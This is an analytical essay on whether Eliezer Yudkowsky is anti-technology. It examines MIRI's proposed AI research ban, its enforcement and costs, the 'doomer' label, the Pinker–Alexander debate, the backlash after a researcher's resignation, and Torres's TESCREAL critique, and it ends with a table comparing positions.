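The proposed research ban is the strongest evidence that Yudkowsky is anti-technology. It would restrict not only AI products but also some research in computer science and semiconductor engineering. In that respect it goes further than the Luddites, who broke knitting frames but had no plan to stop people from studying how to build better ones.

*AI doomers will doom us*, a video script, takes the objection further. It argues that because people can train AI on ordinary processors as well as GPUs, real enforcement would mean policing all computation, ending encryption and watching for suspicious electricity use. The body in charge would then halt other technologies it considered dangerous.

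Scott Alexander answers the first part in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He compares chip controls to the American rules for the sedative Xanax, which require manufacturers and pharmacies to register and submit to inspections but which most other people never notice. Training a single leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do in secret.

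But Alexander is defending Plan A, a milder proposal that would let AI go on improving under a ceiling set by the United States and China. His answer works less well for MIRI's draft, because a model just over MIRI's ceiling needs far less computing power than a leading model, and a cheat would need far fewer phones and laptops. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that a regime based on the draft would have to monitor even small clusters if they could run catastrophically dangerous models. I think the video exaggerates what enforcement would need at first. Whether its prediction came true later would depend mostly on whether the research ban held.

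The fear that the enforcers would move on to other technologies is harder to assess. The draft gives them authority over only AI and chips, and the United States and China would both have to agree to any fundamental change. A future government could still copy the arrangement for other technologies. The video cites nuclear weapons as a danger that humanity handled without such a regime, but this example supports MIRI's case, since the draft borrows many of its inspection rules from nuclear treaties.

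Collier reports another objection, that mainstream AI safety organizations think such policies are impossible to implement and, if they were possible, "would tank the global economy". Scher and colleagues expect costs to industry and financial markets. A crash is plausible, given how much investors have staked on better models. But a crash in AI investment would not stop work on reactors or vaccines, so the risk of one is a reason to consider the ban expensive but only weak evidence that the ban would end progress in general.

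### What would remain, and what medicine would lose

Most computing would carry on as before. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so it would take roughly 50 to 160 home computers to exceed the limit. The draft also explicitly permits narrow AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation. Scher and colleagues say its definition of AI still needs refining so that it doesn't cover spellcheckers.

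Under the draft, people could go on using existing AI models. But Scher and colleagues warned in November 2025 that once a model can either cause a catastrophe simply by running or automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Each stronger generation of models makes it less likely that a government could adopt the draft and leave existing AI alone.

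The benefits we would lose under a ban are easiest to see in medicine. On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal Science in which its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) that the system was right 83% of the time on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for the physicians. Because the cases were simulated, nobody can convert these figures into lives saved, but they make it hard to argue that a ban would mean losing only hypothetical benefits.

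How much of this a ban would take away depends on the version. Under MIRI's draft, hospitals could probably keep using the system, and regulators could authorize special training runs for medical purposes. The main loss would be future improvement, because systems like Microsoft's build on general-purpose language models and the draft forbids making better ones. The Time version would take away more. Its biology exception excludes AI that talks or plans, and a system that questions patients and orders tests has to do both. Closing the large clusters would also remove much of the hardware such systems run on.

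The length of the ban matters even more. Scher and colleagues think it could last decades. They would lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and a consensus that their methods work. Smarter, biologically enhanced researchers might get there sooner. But Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might first want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. A ban with those conditions might never end.

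They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, but that depends on how long the halt lasts. If advanced AI would prevent every death, the assumption most generous to Andreessen, removing a 10% risk would be worth a ten-year delay but not a thirty-year one, during which about 22% of the people now alive would die. That assumption is open to dispute, and anyone who gives weight to future generations will tolerate a much longer delay. But someone who thinks the risk is 10%, expects a great deal from AI and cares mainly about people alive today has good reason to support a short halt and oppose the one MIRI proposes.

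## How the word "doomer" groups him with people he disagrees with

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and someone who thinks it nearly certain can want very different policies, but critics call both "doomers". The explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* defines the word as a label for anyone concerned that AI could cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and notes that people critical of such concerns often use it as an insult. Many AI researchers and heads of AI labs fit this definition because they think extinction is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI fit it too, but they think extinction is highly probable.

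"Doomer" describes a person's forecast about AI, while "Luddite", in its everyday sense, describes their view of technology in general. Knowing one tells you little about the other. An engineer can expect one particular bridge to fall without opposing bridges. A neo-Luddite can distrust most of what Silicon Valley makes and still think talk of extinction is nonsense. A few people share Yudkowsky's forecast that AI will replace humanity but look forward to it, which makes them very unlike Luddites.

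Learning that a stranger is a "doomer" about AI is weak evidence that he is a "Luddite" about other inventions, because people who dislike technology probably expect worse things of AI than people who like it. But Yudkowsky has been writing about other inventions since the 1990s, so readers can learn his attitude from that work instead of guessing it from his AI forecast.

### The case for the word, and against it

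"Doomer" is short and widely understood, and Yudkowsky does predict doom. He can hardly object when people say so, since his book with Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The alternatives also have problems. Yudkowsky has given up on "AI safety" because he thinks it now refers to short-term topics that are easy to fund and publish, and his half-joking substitute, "AI notkilleveryoneism", was unlikely to appear in many headlines. A considered statement about "doomer" from him or Soares is hard to find.

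The word "doomer" leaves out the condition attached to Yudkowsky's prediction. Bensinger and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, list among their key points that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe. He also campaigns for a treaty, which he would have no reason to do if he thought doom was certain.

*Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, objects that the label turns a belief into an identity. When the evidence changes, a person can drop a belief based on arguments and evidence more easily than part of their identity, and Yudkowsky has already reversed his position on AI once.

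The label also suggests a single movement. One commenter on *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objected that talk of a "singular AI doomer movement" mainly helps a critic feel superior. The website Doom or Bloom places Yudkowsky and Soares on the same scale, from doom to bloom, as the technology writer Ed Zitron, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Zitron thinks the AI industry is a bubble, and Bender and Gebru are known for a paper that compared language models to parrots. All of them expect AI to do harm, but Zitron and Bender think companies greatly exaggerate what it can do, while Yudkowsky thinks it will become able to kill everyone.

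### How the press described him in 2025

The New York Times profile of Yudkowsky (Roose, 2025) is headlined *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*. The headline fairly describes his forecast and the policy he supports, and it implies nothing about his view of other technology.

The New Statesman's review of the book was much more hostile. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, calls Yudkowsky the lead "AI Doomer" and says he is not a serious person. But he doesn't accuse him of disliking technology. He says the young Yudkowsky discovered transhumanism after leaving school and was ecstatic about superhuman intelligence, and he thinks Yudkowsky's real subject is his fear of death. Watkins also says that Yudkowsky now rejects the possibility that AI could ever be aligned. This is wrong, since Yudkowsky and Soares think people can solve the problem in principle, and the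 "doomer" label encourages this kind of mistake.

The Guardian's 2024 feature on neo-Luddites, published before the book, came closer to treating fear of AI as fear of technology.

### Pinker and Alexander

From September to November 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about doomers. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and called most doomer scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips.

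Pinker's main objection is that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals to dull humans, to smart humans and then to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what observation and experiment reveal.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that he needs no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that later models will be smarter still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He reminded Pinker that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted further progress. In 2022 the debate was partly about models that could not add one trophy to two, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

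Alexander clearly has the stronger case on the record of predictions. A weaker version of Pinker's point about experiments still holds, because even a very intelligent machine might have to wait for results from the physical world, which could slow it down. Surpassing human ability is also only one step in the argument for extinction.

None of these disagreements is about whether technology is good. Pinker came closest to making it the issue in an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he listed robots and nanobots among doomsday fears, along with overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war. But the list covers alarming predictions in general, including resource shortages, which aren't a technology. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), his complaint was nearly the opposite of an accusation of technophobia.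 He said that parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities had gone from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers".

Pinker also accepts that AI is dangerous, writing in the subtitle of his open letter that the dangers "are real". Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, promises in the subtitle to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". By this distinction, someone can want safeguards against AI without expecting extinction. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, the safeguards Pinker lists include liability and payment for harm.

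The division is useful, but it doesn't cleanly separate Pinker and Alexander. Pinker reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, but Robbins finds that both men call AI dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban. Alexander wants limits on computing power, which would be a safety measure, because he fears doom. He partly shares Yudkowsky's forecast, but on present policy he is closer to Pinker.

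Robbins quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". The joke works better against Yudkowsky's 99.5%.

### After Jacob Coxon resigned

By the loosest definition, "doomer" covers both Yudkowsky and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though Yudkowsky wants to shut down the kind of work Amodei's company does. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that both companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

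In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) attributes the reaction partly to the fact that "fear sells" and partly to AI breakthroughs and an incident involving OpenAI that had already raised the stakes that year. The people he describes were alarmed by particular events in AI and need not have turned against technology.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some tweets called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some tied AI safety to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability law could replace regulation. All nine lines of attack became more common immediately after the resignation. Johnston found that the most active accounts included those of the White House, industry-backed political groups and Andreessen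 Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. President Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Johnston concludes that these figures were trying to make "AI should be regulated" sound like extremism. He searched specifically for attacks, so his results can't show how common they were among critics of AI safety as a whole. He also found people with no known ties to the industry who posted heavily, and a few people on the left who think the danger is industry hype. But his examples do show that people went from using "doomer" for a forecast to using it for a political allegiance. Hardly any of the attacks he describes are about technology in general.

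Ben Goertzel, a researcher who has spent decades trying to build AI with human-level general ability, called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer". In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he thinks the fear was sincere but that an organized network staged the announcement. The media scholar David Karpf also considers the fear sincere, but in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) he says that this is no reason to believe it, since nearly the whole AI safety community belongs to the rationalist movement. Both are accusing Coxon's side of groupthink. Coxon trained the models, so "Luddite" would be a strange label here.

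### The charge that he is too devoted to technology

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, makes the opposite accusation. Torres and Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a family of movements that they think share one techno-utopian worldview:

- **Transhumanism**, which Yudkowsky has held to since his youth.
- **Extropianism**, an early and libertarian form of transhumanism.
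- **Singularitarianism**, which looks forward to the arrival of superhuman AI.
- **Cosmism**, which wants intelligent life to spread through space and transform itself.
- **Rationalism**, the LessWrong community.
- **Effective altruism**.
- **Longtermism**, the view that influencing the far future is a leading moral priority.

In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) argues that the field of AI safety grew out of this worldview. Its founders wanted to become a new posthuman species, settle the universe and fill it with trillions of simulated people. They needed advanced technology to get there, but they soon saw that it could also kill everyone. The obvious response was to ban it, as the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000. Torres says that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a ban unacceptable because it would have meant giving up their utopia. They set out to make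 superhuman AI safe instead.

On this account, an "aligned" AI is one that delivers what Yudkowsky called a "glorious transhumanist future". Torres calls the field's traditional aims "broadly pro-extinctionist" because the future they describe belongs to posthumans.

Torres knows the movement from the inside. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026), Torres recalls being horrified when first reading Ray Kurzweil's predictions, then coming to accept that nothing could stop the technology, and later working as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. Torres now rejects the idea that superhuman AI is inevitable and is founding an anti-TESCREAL institute. In 2019, according to Pinker in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), Torres was still defending people who worried about runaway AI, calling them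 "optimists" who thought our descendants could colonize the universe if we survived.

Torres's history fits the young Yudkowsky well, but it fits his current policy badly because since 2023 he has demanded the option that Torres says the movement refused. Torres could answer that Yudkowsky wants to postpone superhuman AI rather than renounce it, which is roughly true, and Yudkowsky is open about it.

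The argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss the danger. Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk covers the annihilation of intelligent life as well as the loss of its potential, and people can object to being killed without wanting a posthuman utopia. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. It's unlikely that most of these researchers want a posthuman utopia.

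Torres's charge and Peter Thiel's can both be partly right, because Torres describes what Yudkowsky hopes for and Thiel, in the stronger version of his argument, describes what a ban would do.

### Merchant and the table of positions

Brian Merchant, who defends the Luddites, is suspicious of extinction warnings for another reason. He asks how much of the talk is marketing, and why companies that see even an outside chance of killing everyone are still building the product. He took the second question to Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor, whose book *End Times Fascism* is about apocalyptic politics, and they discussed how technology billionaires exploit real crises to sell their products and platforms. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball goes further and describes AI doom as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" (Ball, 2026).

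Alexander points out that researchers outside the companies are worried too, and that several company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. That makes it unlikely that the warnings are a deliberate marketing plot, although a sincere warning can still help sell a product. It doesn't explain why the companies keep building AI, which both Merchant and Yudkowsky ask.

The table below compares these positions. A blank means the works discussed here give no clear answer. Merchant's row is nearly empty because he mostly asks who controls a technology and who profits from it.

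| Position | Is technology good in general? | Should anyone ever build superhuman AI? | Should work on it stop now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes, with rare exceptions, according to the website for his book with Soares | Not with anything like present methods, according to Bensinger and colleagues | Yes, worldwide, as he wrote in Time |
| Neo-Luddites such as Merchant | | | No clear demand, but Merchant asks why companies that fear it keep building it |
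| Torres | | Torres denies that it is inevitable | Torres wants Democrats in Congress to deal urgently with the "out-of-control AI race" |
| Safety advocates who favor regulated development, such as Alexander | | Only if alignment research succeeds, in Robbins's summary of his view | No, but he wants limits on computing power, according to Robbins |
| Accelerationists such as Andreessen | Yes, since his manifesto calls it the only lasting source of growth | Yes, since he hopes in the manifesto for unlimited intelligence | No, since he argues there that delay costs lives |
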